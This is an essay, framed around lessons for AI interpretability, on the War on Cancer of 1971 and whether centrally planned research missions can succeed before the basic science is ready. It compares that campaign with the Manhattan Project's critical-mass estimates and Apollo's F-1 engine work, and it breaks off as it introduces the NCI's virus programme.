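# The War on Cancer and research missions launched before the science was ready: lessons for AI interpretability

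## What did the National Cancer Act promise, and what was known about cancer in 1971?

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the effort that the United States began with the National Cancer Act of 1971. It was a research mission, meaning a funded, centrally planned effort to reach a stated practical goal, often by a stated date. It began before basic research had explained how cancer arises. Basic research aims first to understand something, whatever use may follow. People who want to make artificial intelligence safe face a comparable decision about interpretability, the research that explains what a trained AI model does by examining its internal workings. In both cases, the question is whether money and planning can produce a practical result from a young science or whether understanding has to come first. For cancer, the answer starts with what the Act's sponsors promised and how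 much biologists knew at the time.

### The campaign for a cure

Congress founded the National Cancer Institute (NCI) in 1937. It was the first of the disease institutes that grew into the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal government's main medical research body, and it stayed small for a decade. According to the NCI's *Fact Book* (1974), its appropriation was $1.8 million in fiscal 1947, $14.5 million a year later, and $111 million by 1961.

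That growth owed much to Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist. According to *Cancer Crusade*, Rettig's (1977) history of the Act, she asked the American Society for the Control of Cancer in 1943 what it spent on research and learned that it spent nothing. With her husband Albert, a former advertising executive, and a group of friends from business, she took control of the society from the physicians who ran it. They renamed it the American Cancer Society and raised money through modern publicity. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, an essay on Lasker's career, gives the society's income for 1948 as $14 million, a quarter of which went to research grants. Albert Lasker died of cancer in 1952. After that, she grew impatient with laboratory work that led to no therapies, and she pressed Congress to pay for drug testing.

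By the late 1960s Mary Lasker's old methods no longer worked. Her chief allies in Congress had gone, a new Republican administration wanted to hold spending down, and the NCI's appropriation rose only from $183 million in fiscal 1968 to $190 million in fiscal 1970, less than inflation. So she turned to the public. In 1969 she and her friends formed the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which ran full-page advertisements in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* on 9 December under the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." The committee proposed to conquer the disease by 1976, the country's bicentennial. Its scientific authority was Sidney Farber, a Boston physician who had used drugs to bring about remissions of childhood leukaemia in the late 1940s. "We are so close to a cure for cancer," he said. He believed the country lacked only the will and the kind of money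 and planning that had put a man on the Moon five months earlier.

In the summer of 1970, both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution that made the conquest of cancer by 1976 a "national crusade". Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, the NCI or the American Cancer Society called this goal preposterous, and that the scientific community kept silent too.

Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for health, had meanwhile set up a Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer. He remembered experts testifying years before that spending a billion dollars a year would lead to the cause and cure of cancer within a decade, and he wanted a way to spend that money. Lasker largely chose the members. Half were physicians and scientists, and half were lay people, including several Republican businessmen whose presence would make it harder for the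 Nixon administration to object. Benno Schmidt, the managing partner of a New York investment firm, chaired the panel. Its staff director, Robert Sweek, came from the Atomic Energy Commission, where he had managed a programme to develop a new type of nuclear reactor. Sweek gave the NCI's director the ten-volume plan for that reactor to study.

The Panel made three recommendations in its December 1970 report. The first was to create a new agency, the National Cancer Authority, which would take over the NCI, operate outside the NIH and have a legal mission to conquer cancer "at the earliest possible time". The second was to draw up a comprehensive national plan. The third was to increase funding from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to $400 million in fiscal 1972, and to between $800 million and $1 billion by fiscal 1976. To support the case for a new agency, the Panel pointed out that the government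 had given earlier scientific projects of this size to independent bodies, which everyone understood to mean NASA and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

How the Panel reached these conclusions matters for judging whether the field was ready. When Schmidt asked the members in September 1970 whether they supported the separation from the NIH, only five did. He and Lasker won over the others within weeks. The Panel never consulted the leaders of the NIH or of its parent department. The scientific members finished their survey of the field in November, nearly two months after the Panel had settled its main recommendations. Rettig concludes that the survey served to legitimise a decision already made, and he reports critics' complaint that the recommendations did not follow from the survey.

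President Richard Nixon adopted the cause in his State of the Union address of 22 January 1971. He said he would ask for an extra $100 million and called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon. Three days later Senator Edward Kennedy, whom many expected to run against him in 1972, introduced the Panel's bill in the Senate. In KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* (2021), the historian of science Robin Wolfe Scheffler argues that Nixon embraced the war on cancer to take an issue away from rivals like Kennedy, and had no particular desire to act on the disease himself.

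The dispute in 1971 was less about money than about whether cancer research should have an agency separate from the NIH. The NIH's director, Robert Marston, immediately told a reporter that he opposed a separate agency, and the White House sided with him for about five months. In May Nixon announced a cancer programme of his own. The Senate passed its bill by 79 votes to 1 in July, and the House passed a different one by 350 to 5 in November. A conference of the two chambers reached a compromise that kept the NCI inside the NIH but gave it privileges that no other institute had. Nixon signed the Act on 23 December 1971.

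### What the Act provided

The Act authorised $1.59 billion over three years: $420 million for fiscal 1972, $530 million for 1973 and $640 million for 1974. It let the President appoint the NCI's director, and it let the director send his budget request straight to the White House instead of through the NIH. It created a three-member President's Cancer Panel to oversee the programme and a 23-member National Cancer Advisory Board. It also authorised an international data bank, a scheme to help states and hospitals apply what doctors already knew, and fifteen new centres for research, training and demonstrating treatments. It required the director to draw up a five-year plan.

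The Act set no date for a cure. The year 1976 came from the advertisement and the 1970 resolution. The law's stated purpose was only to strengthen the NCI so that it could carry on the national effort against cancer more effectively. Judging the mission by its promise therefore requires choosing between the statute and the campaign that produced it. The public heard the campaign, and many people expected a cure within five years, according to KFF Health News.

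The NCI's staff approached the plan much like an engineering problem. They divided a single goal, to reduce the incidence of cancer and the illness and deaths it causes, into seven objectives, the objectives into 35 approaches, and the approaches into smaller elements and project areas. About 250 scientists and physicians filled in the detail in some forty panels between October 1971 and March 1972, and the result ran to seven volumes. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, led by the physician Lewis Thomas, reviewed the plan. In its first annual letter to Nixon, the President's Cancer Panel (1973) passed on the committee's main warning that central planning suits some kinds of investigation very well but is far less suited to other kinds that the cancer problem also needs. The panel assured him that the NCI's director recognised this limit. Rettig found that the plan helped the NCI explain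 itself to Congress but had little effect on how it ran its programmes day to day.

The choice between planning and freedom showed more clearly in how the NCI paid for research. A grant funds a question that a scientist proposes, while a contract buys work that the agency has specified. At the NIH, committees of other scientists judged which grant proposals deserved support. The NCI had used contracts increasingly since the mid-1950s, first to test drugs and later to look for viruses that cause human cancer. University scientists accepted contracts for large-scale testing or for supplying materials such as virus stocks and cell lines, but they disliked contracts for research aimed at new knowledge, because they believed those proposals escaped the strict review that grant applications had to pass. In fiscal 1972 the NCI spent $320 million outside its own laboratories, $194 million of it by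 grant and $126 million by contract. The President's Cancer Panel found that grant and contract spending were about equal once construction and training were left out. Roughly half of the $320 million went to basic research. The mission was thus never the pure crash programme its critics had feared in 1970, and basic scientists were among its main beneficiaries.

### How much the money grew

Accounts of the budget differ widely. Rettig wrote in 1977 that the government was financing cancer research on a scale "fully four times as great" as before the Act. The National Library of Medicine describes the outlays as "hardly lavish" and barely keeping up with inflation during the 1970s. The yearly figures show how both accounts could arise.

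| Fiscal year | NCI appropriation ($ million) | In 1970 prices ($ million, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 190.5 | 190 |
| 1971 | 230.4 | 221 |
| 1972 | 378.8 | 352 |
| 1973 | 492.2 | 430 |
| 1974 | 527 or 551.2 | 415 or 434 |
| 1975 | 692 | 499 |
| 1976 | 762 | 520 |

The amounts up to 1973 come from the National Cancer Institute, and those for 1975 and 1976 come from Rettig. Their figures for 1974 differ. The institute published the higher one in January 1974, halfway through the fiscal year, and Rettig later took the lower one from the NIH. The right-hand column adjusts the amounts for inflation using the yearly average of the US consumer price index. This adjustment is rough because fiscal years then ran from July to June and laboratory costs may not follow household prices.

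The budget quadrupled in current dollars between 1970 and 1976. After inflation it grew to about 2.7 times its 1970 level, still a very large increase for any field of science in six years. Most of the real increase came by 1973. Over the next three years the appropriation rose by 55 per cent and prices by 28 per cent, so the real gain was about a fifth, with hardly any between 1973 and 1974. The claim that funding barely matched inflation is fair only for that one year, not for the first half of the decade as a whole.

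Two other funding gaps help explain why people at the time could call the programme both well funded and underfunded. Congress authorised $1.59 billion for the first three years but appropriated about $1.4 billion. The administration then withheld some of that money. For fiscal 1973, it allowed the NCI to spend $432 million of the $492 million appropriated. The President's Cancer Panel complained that this left the new centres and immunology research with less than the minimum they needed. The 1976 appropriation came close to the $800 million that the Panel of Consultants had requested, but inflation had by then reduced its value by about a third.

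### What biologists knew

Cancer is a large family of diseases. Around 1970, doctors could distinguish nearly a hundred varieties by organ and type of cell. In all of them, cells multiply without the normal controls and can travel through the blood or lymph to start new growths elsewhere. This spread is usually the cause of death. In 1970 cancer killed about 331,000 Americans, about 17 per cent of all deaths that year.

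Doctors had three treatments. Surgery was the most common, and it often cured solid tumours that had not yet spread. About 85 per cent of women treated for breast cancer were alive five years later if the tumour had still been confined to the breast, and 53 per cent if it had reached the surrounding region. For lung cancer the figures were 29 and 9 per cent. Surgeons had found that cutting out more tissue did not raise the cure rate, so surgery offered little prospect of further improvement. Higher doses and narrower beams had made radiotherapy much better over twenty years. In early Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, intensive radiotherapy could keep 75 per cent of patients alive for five years.

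Chemotherapy, the newest of the three treatments, was the one that gave people hope, because a drug can reach cancer cells that have already spread. It had lengthened the median survival of children with acute leukaemia from four months to about three years in many clinics, and it worked to some extent against several rare tumours. Together, these advances had raised the share of patients who lived for five years after treatment from fewer than one in five in 1930 to one in three by the late 1950s.

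Most of this success came from trial and error. Chemotherapy rests on the idea that cancer cells differ from normal cells in some way that lets a chemical kill them without doing equal harm to normal cells. The drugs showed that such differences exist, but not what they are. The Panel of Consultants' own scientific survey listed discovering "specific and constant chemical differences between normal and cancer cells" as a major goal still to be reached.

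In 1971 researchers had a good deal of evidence about the causes of cancer but no agreed explanation. Epidemiologists knew that cigarettes caused most lung cancer and sunlight most skin cancer, and they had traced other cancers to particular chemicals in the workplace. Nuclear radiation was another suspected cause. Other researchers favoured viruses, which cause cancers in animals, but no one had yet confirmed a case in humans. Others thought cancer came from a change in the cell's own genes, which a person inherits or a cell acquires and passes on to its descendants. Some physicians even blamed the emotional strains of modern life.

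Some of these theories could be true together. A chemical or radiation might damage a gene, and a virus might carry a new one into the cell. But nobody could describe the steps by which a normal cell becomes malignant, so nobody knew which of the proposed causes mattered most, or whether a hundred kinds of cancer shared one mechanism or had many. Planners therefore had no theory they could use to decide where the money would do the most good.

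The scientific survey listed 103 promising areas: 22 in cancer biology, 23 in immunology, 16 in the study of cancer viruses, 14 in chemical causes and 28 under other headings. Its tone was hopeful, and it compared the state of cancer drugs with that of drugs against infection in 1937, just before antibiotics. It also acknowledged gaps in what was known. Many placed their hopes in immunology, but the survey noted that stimulating the body's defences might set immune cells to reject a tumour while also producing antibodies that got in their way. Rettig read the survey as a record of small steps, and judged that the scientists on the Panel had been unable to show that any major advance was close.

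### The objections and the reply

The best-known objection came from Sol Spiegelman, director of Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, who used Farber's comparison to argue against him. In a remark that the National Library of Medicine quotes, Spiegelman likened an all-out search for a cure at that time to attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". He meant that cancer researchers lacked the kind of theory that had let the Moon landing's engineers calculate what they needed.

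Marston made a similar case in more detail in a memorandum of December 1970. "[T]he basic lack in the cancer problem is fundamental knowledge of life processes," he wrote, and he did not think a lack of central coordination was holding the field back. He expected the missing knowledge to come from scientists following their own questions, some of whom would not be working on cancer at all. He wanted to keep the NCI where it was because virologists, immunologists and cell biologists in the other institutes were doing work that cancer researchers would need. He also warned that doubling the spending in a single year would overload the available laboratories and trained people, so that each extra dollar would buy less. He agreed with the Panel that the field deserved more money, but he objected to the pace of the increase and to the separate agency.

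James Shannon, who had led the NIH through its great expansion until 1968, was angrier. He wanted any increase to go to basic research, with the NIH rather than Congress deciding how to distribute it, and he deplored science policy made by "uncritical zealots" and "rapacious empire builders". Critics from public health thought the government already spent too much on looking for cures and too little on proven measures, such as campaigning against smoking and removing carcinogens from workplaces. They thought enough was already known about cancer to act on, and that the mission had the wrong aim.

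The dispute between planners and basic scientists was decades old by the time of the Act. In 1945 a committee of medical advisers told Vannevar Bush, who was preparing the government's plans for science after the war, that medical research could be done through a coordinated attack on one disease or through independent study of the body and what harms it. Both had succeeded during the war, with malaria drugs coming from a coordinated attack and penicillin from fundamental research. But the advisers preferred independent study. "Discovery cannot be achieved by directive," they wrote, and most academic scientists still agreed with them in 1971.

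Lasker and her allies answered that patients could not wait. They argued that the major diseases killed so many people that doctors should use whatever results they had at once and pursue many clinical leads together, before the basic science was complete. Farber had been saying since 1952 that the laboratories were far ahead of the clinics, and that compounds which might help people sat unused because there were too few teams and facilities to try them. He could point to cancers that were already responding to drugs whose action nobody fully understood. Spiegelman's comparison with a Moon landing does not allow for trial and error, which is how doctors had begun to control leukaemia.

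Farber's success proved that doctors could treat a cancer before they understood it, but it gave no reason to expect the same for the common cancers, let alone by 1976. The cancers that responded best to drugs were mostly fast-growing ones of the blood and lymph. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) forecast that leukaemias and lymphomas would make up about 7 per cent of new cases in 1974. Solid tumours of the lung, breast and bowel were far more common, and for these the first hope was still early detection and surgery. In the 1950s the first director of the NCI's drug-testing programme had wrongly predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow" the early results, and by 1957 the programme took almost half of the institute's budget.

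The supporters' stronger argument did not depend on any new discovery. Many cancer physicians believed that doctors were curing about a third of patients and could cure 50 to 60 per cent if everyone received the best existing care. If they were right, a mission to build centres and spread good practice was worth its cost whatever the state of basic biology. The estimate was open to doubt, because specialists disagreed about which treatments were best. But money and organisation could plausibly improve care, and Spiegelman's objection does not apply to that task. The campaign's weakness was that it presented this task and the search for a general cure as one job with one deadline.

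Schmidt, who had done more than anyone except Lasker to bring the Act about, soon drew back from the deadline. He became chairman of the President's Cancer Panel, which wrote to Nixon in January 1973, thirteen months after the Act became law. The panel reported good progress but also "enormous areas of ignorance about cancer". It said that cancer was many diseases with a variety of causes and was unlikely to have one cure or one vaccine. The members asked Nixon not to regard the work as a crash programme seeking a single solution, and warned him that the answers would not come "quickly or easily".

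## Did the Manhattan Project and Apollo rest on settled science?

The campaigners for the National Cancer Act cited the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models, and Spiegelman replied that the Moon landing had a theory behind it that cancer research lacked. The science behind both projects was less settled than people often infer from this reply. One of the two atomic bomb designs used plutonium, an element still undiscovered when the first official studies began. The main engine of the Moon rocket kept destroying itself, and nobody could calculate how to stop it.

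Both projects had a governing theory, meaning a tested theory good enough to calculate whether a goal is possible and which quantities determine that. Most of the engineering can still be unsolved, and some of the quantities may be poorly known. Physicists working on the bomb could do a lot with their theory even when they had a crucial number wrong.

### The first estimate of a critical mass

Over Christmas 1938 the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out from the chemist Otto Hahn's results that uranium nuclei were splitting in two. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If each fission causes more than one other on average, the chain reaction grows very quickly. Niels Bohr argued that the fission came mainly from uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium.

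In 1939, Rudolf Peierls, a theoretical physicist in Birmingham, published a formula for the amount of material a chain reaction needs. He put no numbers into it because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. According to Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), Frisch, who had also moved to Birmingham, asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235. They answered the question in March in a paper for the British government, now known as the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940).

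The calculation compares the neutrons that fission produces throughout a lump of uranium with those that escape through its surface. In a small lump, too many escape and the reaction dies out. A larger sphere has more volume for each unit of surface, and at a certain radius the surplus of neutrons from fission balances the loss. The mass of that sphere is the critical mass.

Frisch and Peierls needed three numbers. They took 2.3 as the number of neutrons released per fission and 15 grams per cubic centimetre as the density of the metal. The third was the fission cross-section, which is the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. They assumed 10 barns, a barn being 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. They also assumed that neutrons do not scatter appreciably off nuclei. The estimate then follows in three steps:

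1. At that density a cubic centimetre holds about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei. With a cross-section of 10 barns, a neutron travels 2.6 centimetres on average before it causes a fission. This distance is the mean free path.
2. For 2.3 neutrons per fission, Peierls's formula gives a critical radius of 0.8 times the mean free path, or 2.1 centimetres.
3. A sphere of that radius and density weighs about 600 grams.

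The modern value is about 46 kilograms, so the estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 80. The main error was in the cross-section. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives the modern value as 1.2 barns for the fast neutrons that matter in a bomb. Frisch and Peierls had no measurement for pure uranium-235 and had wrongly argued from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission.

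Frisch and Peierls were also lucky, because they seem not to have known about a measurement on natural uranium that Merle Tuve's group in Washington had published in 1939. It implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. In Frisch and Peierls's method the critical mass rises with the cube of the mean free path, so Tuve's figure would have given them nearly nine tonnes, and they might well have dropped the idea of a bomb.

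Physicists still disagree about how much credit Frisch and Peierls's calculation deserves. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls its cross-section and its neglect of scattering physically wrong assumptions, but Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis "fundamentally sound". Both descriptions are fair. The inputs were poor, but Frisch and Peierls had identified which ones mattered, so other physicists knew what to check.

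James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, was the first to do so. He remembered Tuve's result and saw that 10 barns was far too high. He also suspected that Tuve's figure was too low, and in 1940 he began new measurements with Frisch at Liverpool. By the summer of 1941, the British government's committee on the bomb, code-named MAUD, had a much better estimate. The table shows how the figure changed, using the values Mark Chadwick collected.

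| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD committee | 9 kg likely, 43 kg at worst |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | 2 to 100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| April 1943 | Los Alamos laboratory | 60 kg |
| Today | Computer simulation with modern data | 46 kg |

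### Why the error did not change the decision

The two governments needed to know whether an aircraft could carry a bomb and whether factories could produce enough material for it. Both were possible whether the bomb needed 600 grams of material or 46 kilograms. The American committee's estimate ranged from 2 to 100 kilograms, but its members could still call their conclusion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be" because every value in that range led to the same decision.

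Measurements like those at Liverpool could have shown that a bomb was impractical, which would have given the committees good reason to stop before anyone had built a factory. If the fission cross-section were ten times smaller than it is, the formula that physicists used later in the war would give a critical mass of several tonnes.

The error did matter for the size of the factories. Frisch and Peierls estimated that about 100,000 tubes, each using heat to separate the two forms of uranium slightly, would yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, the one-kilogram bomb they had in mind would have taken ten days, while a single critical mass of 46 kilograms would have taken fifteen months. James Chadwick treated producing the uranium as a separate problem from making it explode. He told American visitors in October 1941 that there was a 99 per cent chance of an explosive reaction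 if somebody could supply pure uranium-235.

The large spending came after these estimates. According to *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017), the United States had spent about $300,000 on research into fission and uranium separation by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The factories that followed cost close to $2 billion. By the time the Army took charge in August 1942, the British and American committees had both concluded that a bomb was feasible.

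### What Los Alamos could calculate at the start

The laboratory that designed the bomb opened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in the spring of 1943. That April, the theorist Robert Serber gave the newcomers five introductory lectures. According to the lecture notes (Serber and Condon, 1943), the object was to produce "a practical military weapon". The notes give a good picture of what physicists could and could not work out in advance.

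Serber treated the spread of neutrons through the metal as a problem in diffusion, much as a physicist would treat the spread of heat. In the simplest version the critical radius is

R = π × √[ λ_f × λ_t / 3(ν − 1) ]

Here λ_f is the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission, λ_t is roughly the distance it travels before a collision of any kind, and ν is the number of neutrons per fission. Serber's values gave a critical mass of 200 kilograms, which was too high, partly because this version treats the escape of neutrons at the surface too crudely. A better treatment brought the figure down to 60 kilograms.

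The laboratory had a good theory but lacked good values for the constants in it. When Mark Chadwick put modern measurements into the refined formula from 1943, it gave a critical mass of 55 kilograms, against 46 from a full computer simulation, and a radius only 6 per cent too large. John Manley, who helped plan the experiments, told the same conference that they needed the number and energies of the neutrons from fission, and the probabilities of fission, capture and scattering at every energy up to about five million electronvolts.

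The staff turned that list into a research programme. They took apart four university accelerators, rebuilt them at Los Alamos and learned to measure extremely small samples, because they had hardly any enriched uranium or plutonium yet. Uncertainties that had often exceeded 25 to 50 per cent fell to between 5 and 10 per cent by 1945. Estimates of the critical mass swung widely in the meantime, and the scientists' morale rose and fell with them. The early figure of 60 kilograms was also partly luck, because the staff had overestimated the fission cross-section and underestimated the number of neutrons, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

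*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) records Serber's warning that the critical masses were "still quite uncertain" and would have to be determined "by actual test" once there was enough metal. The metal began to reach Los Alamos only in late 1944. Until then, the designers worked mainly from calculations and knew which of their figures were uncertain.

### Two routes and the plutonium crisis

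Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, pursued two kinds of bomb with different weak points. A uranium bomb was fairly easy to design, but uranium-235 is chemically the same as the rest of the metal and very hard to separate from it. A nuclear reactor can make plutonium from ordinary uranium, and chemists can then extract it because it is a different element. But researchers at Berkeley had discovered plutonium only in December 1940. In 1942 the purified supply was two millionths of a gram, and even in 1943 the scientists could only guess at many of its properties.

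Some of the risk had been removed by then. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), this also showed that large-scale plutonium production was feasible. The Army built plants for uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and for plutonium at Hanford, Washington.

Los Alamos at first planned to use a gun mechanism for both the uranium and plutonium bombs. The gun would fire one piece of metal into another, and together they would exceed the critical mass. The pieces would take about 100 microseconds to come together. If a stray neutron started the reaction during that time, the bomb would blow itself apart with only a small part of its intended force.

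In 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè found that plutonium from a reactor would supply far too many stray neutrons for a gun-type bomb. Some nuclei of plutonium-239, the form the designers wanted, absorb an extra neutron in the reactor and become plutonium-240, which often splits on its own and releases neutrons. Reed calculates that if just 1 per cent of the metal were plutonium-240, six kilograms, the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, would release about seven neutrons while a gun was bringing the pieces together. That made a premature reaction almost certain. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) also gives this discovery as the reason the gun design was ruled out for plutonium.

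Glenn Seaborg, one of the element's discoverers, had foreseen the possibility around the time of Serber's lectures, but nobody had enough reactor-made plutonium to check it. After the measurement, Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around implosion, a method in which surrounding explosives crush the plutonium much faster than a gun could bring two pieces together. The laboratory tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The military used the uranium bomb three weeks later without a test, since its design was simple and there was little uranium-235 to spare.

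It is hard to call the science settled when a discovery ruined one of the two bomb designs more than a year after the laboratory opened. But the governing theory limited the damage. Once the physicists had one new number, they could immediately calculate that the gun would fail and how fast a replacement had to be. The uranium bomb did not depend on solving the problem, so the crisis threatened the number of bombs more than the chance of having one. Even so, Reed regards the whole effort as a tremendous gamble.

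### The rocket equation

Apollo had a much older governing theory. Newton's laws gave the paths that a spacecraft could follow, and the rocket equation, usually named after the Russian pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, gave the fuel it would need:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

In the rocket equation, the gain in speed, Δv, equals the speed of the exhaust, v, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the rocket's mass before firing, m₀, divided by its mass afterwards, m₁. The equation does not include the rocket's diameter or the power of its engines. An engineer can increase Δv by making the exhaust faster or by making fuel a larger share of the rocket's mass, but because of the logarithm, each extra tonne of fuel adds less speed than the one before.

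The Saturn V, which carried the Apollo crews, weighed 6.5 million pounds (about 2.95 million kilograms) at launch. Its first stage had five F-1 engines, each of which burned 797 kilograms of kerosene and 1,808 kilograms of liquid oxygen per second (Oefelein and Yang, 1993, *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*). If all five fire for 150 seconds, they burn about 1.95 million kilograms and leave 1 million. The ratio of starting to final mass is then 2.97, which has a natural logarithm of 1.09. The effective exhaust speed was about 2.6 kilometres per second at sea level and 3.0 higher up. Multiplying these speeds by 1.09 gives a speed gain of between 2.8 and 3.3 kilometres per second, before losses to gravity and air resistance.

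A spacecraft needs about 11 kilometres per second to reach the Moon, far more than the first stage alone could provide. The equation shows that a single kerosene stage would need a mass ratio of almost 40 to reach that speed, leaving 2.5 per cent of the launch weight for the tanks, the engines, the crew and everything they needed. Engineers therefore built the rocket in several stages, each dropped when empty. Burning liquid hydrogen instead of kerosene also helped. According to NASA's *Stages to Saturn*, a history of the rocket, hydrogen can give 40 per cent more thrust for the same rate of fuel use. In the equation, that is the same as a 40 per cent faster exhaust, which lowers the required ratio from almost 40 to about 14.

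Engineers knew of this advantage long before they could use it. Tsiolkovsky proposed a hydrogen engine in 1903, when liquid hydrogen was a laboratory curiosity. In 1946 a US Navy committee proposed a hydrogen-fuelled rocket to put a satellite into orbit, and a contractor's study confirmed it was feasible. The Navy gave up the project when cost estimates ranged from $8 million to $82 million and nobody could name an immediate military use. But the work left test engines and a liquid hydrogen plant, and a government laboratory in Cleveland continued research through the 1950s. When a committee recommended hydrogen for the Saturn's upper stages, it could draw on about fifteen years of experiments.

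### The engine that nobody could calculate

The rocket equation gives the exhaust speed that a mission needs, but it doesn't show how to build an engine that survives firing. In May 1961, when the United States set a goal of landing on the Moon before 1970, American astronauts had spent a total of fifteen minutes in space. The F-1 engine was already in development but was having problems.

The difficulty was combustion instability. Inside the engine, streams of kerosene and liquid oxygen spray through thousands of holes in a plate called the injector, mix and burn at very high pressure. If the burning varies slightly from place to place, it can set off pressure waves, like sound in an organ pipe. The waves disturb the burning further, which strengthens them. In the F-1, this could burn through the chamber wall within milliseconds. During 44 early injector tests between January 1959 and May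 1960, the engine became unstable 20 times without any outside disturbance, with pressure swings larger than the average chamber pressure.

Rocketdyne, the company that built the F-1, had a smaller engine, the H-1, that burned the same propellants, but enlarging the H-1's injector to F-1 size proved "basically impossible". NASA's history attributes the F-1's troubles mainly to "proportions, not innovations". Understanding the small engine well enough to fly it did not let engineers predict how a large one would behave.

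The mission could not easily do without the F-1. Each engine produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust and the rocket weighed 6.5 million pounds, so it needed all five engines to lift off. In October 1962 NASA and Rocketdyne began an all-out effort called Project First to make the engine stable. By September 1966 they had run about 2,000 full-scale tests, out of some 3,200 during the engine's whole development. They tried fourteen basic arrangements of the injector holes and fifteen layouts of baffles, copper dividers that stand up from the injector and break its face into compartments. More than 90 per cent of the tests used two closely related hole patterns with a thirteen-compartment baffle, because these looked the most promising.

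A smooth run could have been luck, so the engineers provoked the instability by setting off a small explosive charge inside the running engine. The blast roughly doubled the pressure, and the engineers timed how long the disturbance took to die away. It never died away by itself with flat injectors, but it did with the baffles and a long series of smaller changes. NASA qualified the engine for crewed flight in September 1966. According to NASA's account, 65 of these engines flew on 13 rockets between 1967 and 1973 without any instability.

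Research teams built narrow test chambers with transparent walls to watch the propellants burn, and they learned that larger fuel holes helped by moving the flame away from the injector. These experiments guided the engineers' search but did not replace it. In 1993, more than twenty years after the first landing, Oefelein and Yang wrote that data from full-scale tests were still the largest and most reliable source of information for designing such engines, and that the basic mechanisms remained poorly understood.

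Doctors had also made their first gains against leukaemia by trial and error, but the F-1 engineers had far better conditions for it. They learned the result of a firing within seconds, could destroy an engine and build another, and had to make only one design work. Cancer physicians judged a treatment by how many patients were alive years later, and what worked against one cancer often did not work against another.

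Testing did not remove every surprise from Apollo either. Marshall Space Flight Center's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* (1968) describes the rocket's second flight, an uncrewed test in April 1968. Two engines in the second stage shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart in space. The flight fully achieved nine of its sixteen main objectives. Fifteen months later, another Saturn V launched the first crew to land on the Moon.

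### How cancer researchers explained the difference

Arthur Upton, who directed the NCI from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why the War on Cancer was moving more slowly than the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the two projects it imitated. In *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of statements for the Act's twentieth anniversary, he wrote that those projects were "essentially engineering efforts" because the science had advanced far enough for planners to conceive and schedule them in detail. Cancer research, he explained, depended on further discoveries, and nobody could predict their nature or extent without a better understanding of the biology.

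Upton's first point is too strong. In 1943 nobody had planned for the plutonium gun to fail or scheduled the invention of a working implosion bomb, and in 1961 nobody knew how many test engines it would take to fix the F-1. His second point is more convincing. The physicists at Los Alamos could list the quantities they had to measure and calculate what each result would mean for the bomb. The NCI's planners had 35 approaches and the Panel of Consultants had 103 promising areas to search, but no theory connected a result in any of them to the chance of a cure, so planners could not tell how close they were to one.

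Nearly fifty years after the Act, Craig Thompson, then president of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, gave a similar explanation when looking back on 1971 and on the "Cancer Moonshot" of 2016, a government initiative that had revived the comparison. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible*, he calls the Moon landing "primarily a spectacular engineering effort" and says NASA had "all the necessary physics knowledge in hand". NASA did understand gravity and motion, which decided whether the trip was possible, but it did not fully understand how fuel burns in a large engine. Its engineers could manage without that knowledge because they knew exactly what the engine had to do and could find a working design by experiment.

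A governing theory also lets planners order things years before anyone needs them. In *Biden's new 'cancer moonshot' exposes the enduring flaws in our efforts*, the journalist Clifton Leaf (2022) gives the example of the Crawlerway, the 3.5-mile road to the Saturn V's launch pad. Builders spent about thirty months on it and finished in February 1966, more than a year before the complete rocket first flew. The road could bear 18.5 million pounds, and someone had to know in advance that it would be needed and how strong to make it.

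Leaf still sees a place for planning in cancer research. He argues that the field needs its own infrastructure, such as common data formats, shared tissue collections and better ways to bring patients into clinical trials. Fewer than 5 per cent of cancer patients were joining trials when he first published the essay in 2016. Planners can specify this kind of work without knowing how a normal cell becomes malignant, but they would have needed that knowledge to plan the cure that campaigners had promised by 1976.

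## What happened when the search for human cancer viruses was run as a planned mission?

In 1964, seven years before the National Cancer Act, the NCI began to run one part of cancer research the way NASA ran Apollo. Its virus programme, which lasted until 1978, was a planned search for a virus that causes cancer in people, with a vaccine to follow. It is the clearest trial in the War on Cancer of planned research on an immature science. The managers had a fixed goal, a growing budget and direct control over what their scientists worked on, but they had no governing theory with which to determine whether the virus existed or how to recognise it.

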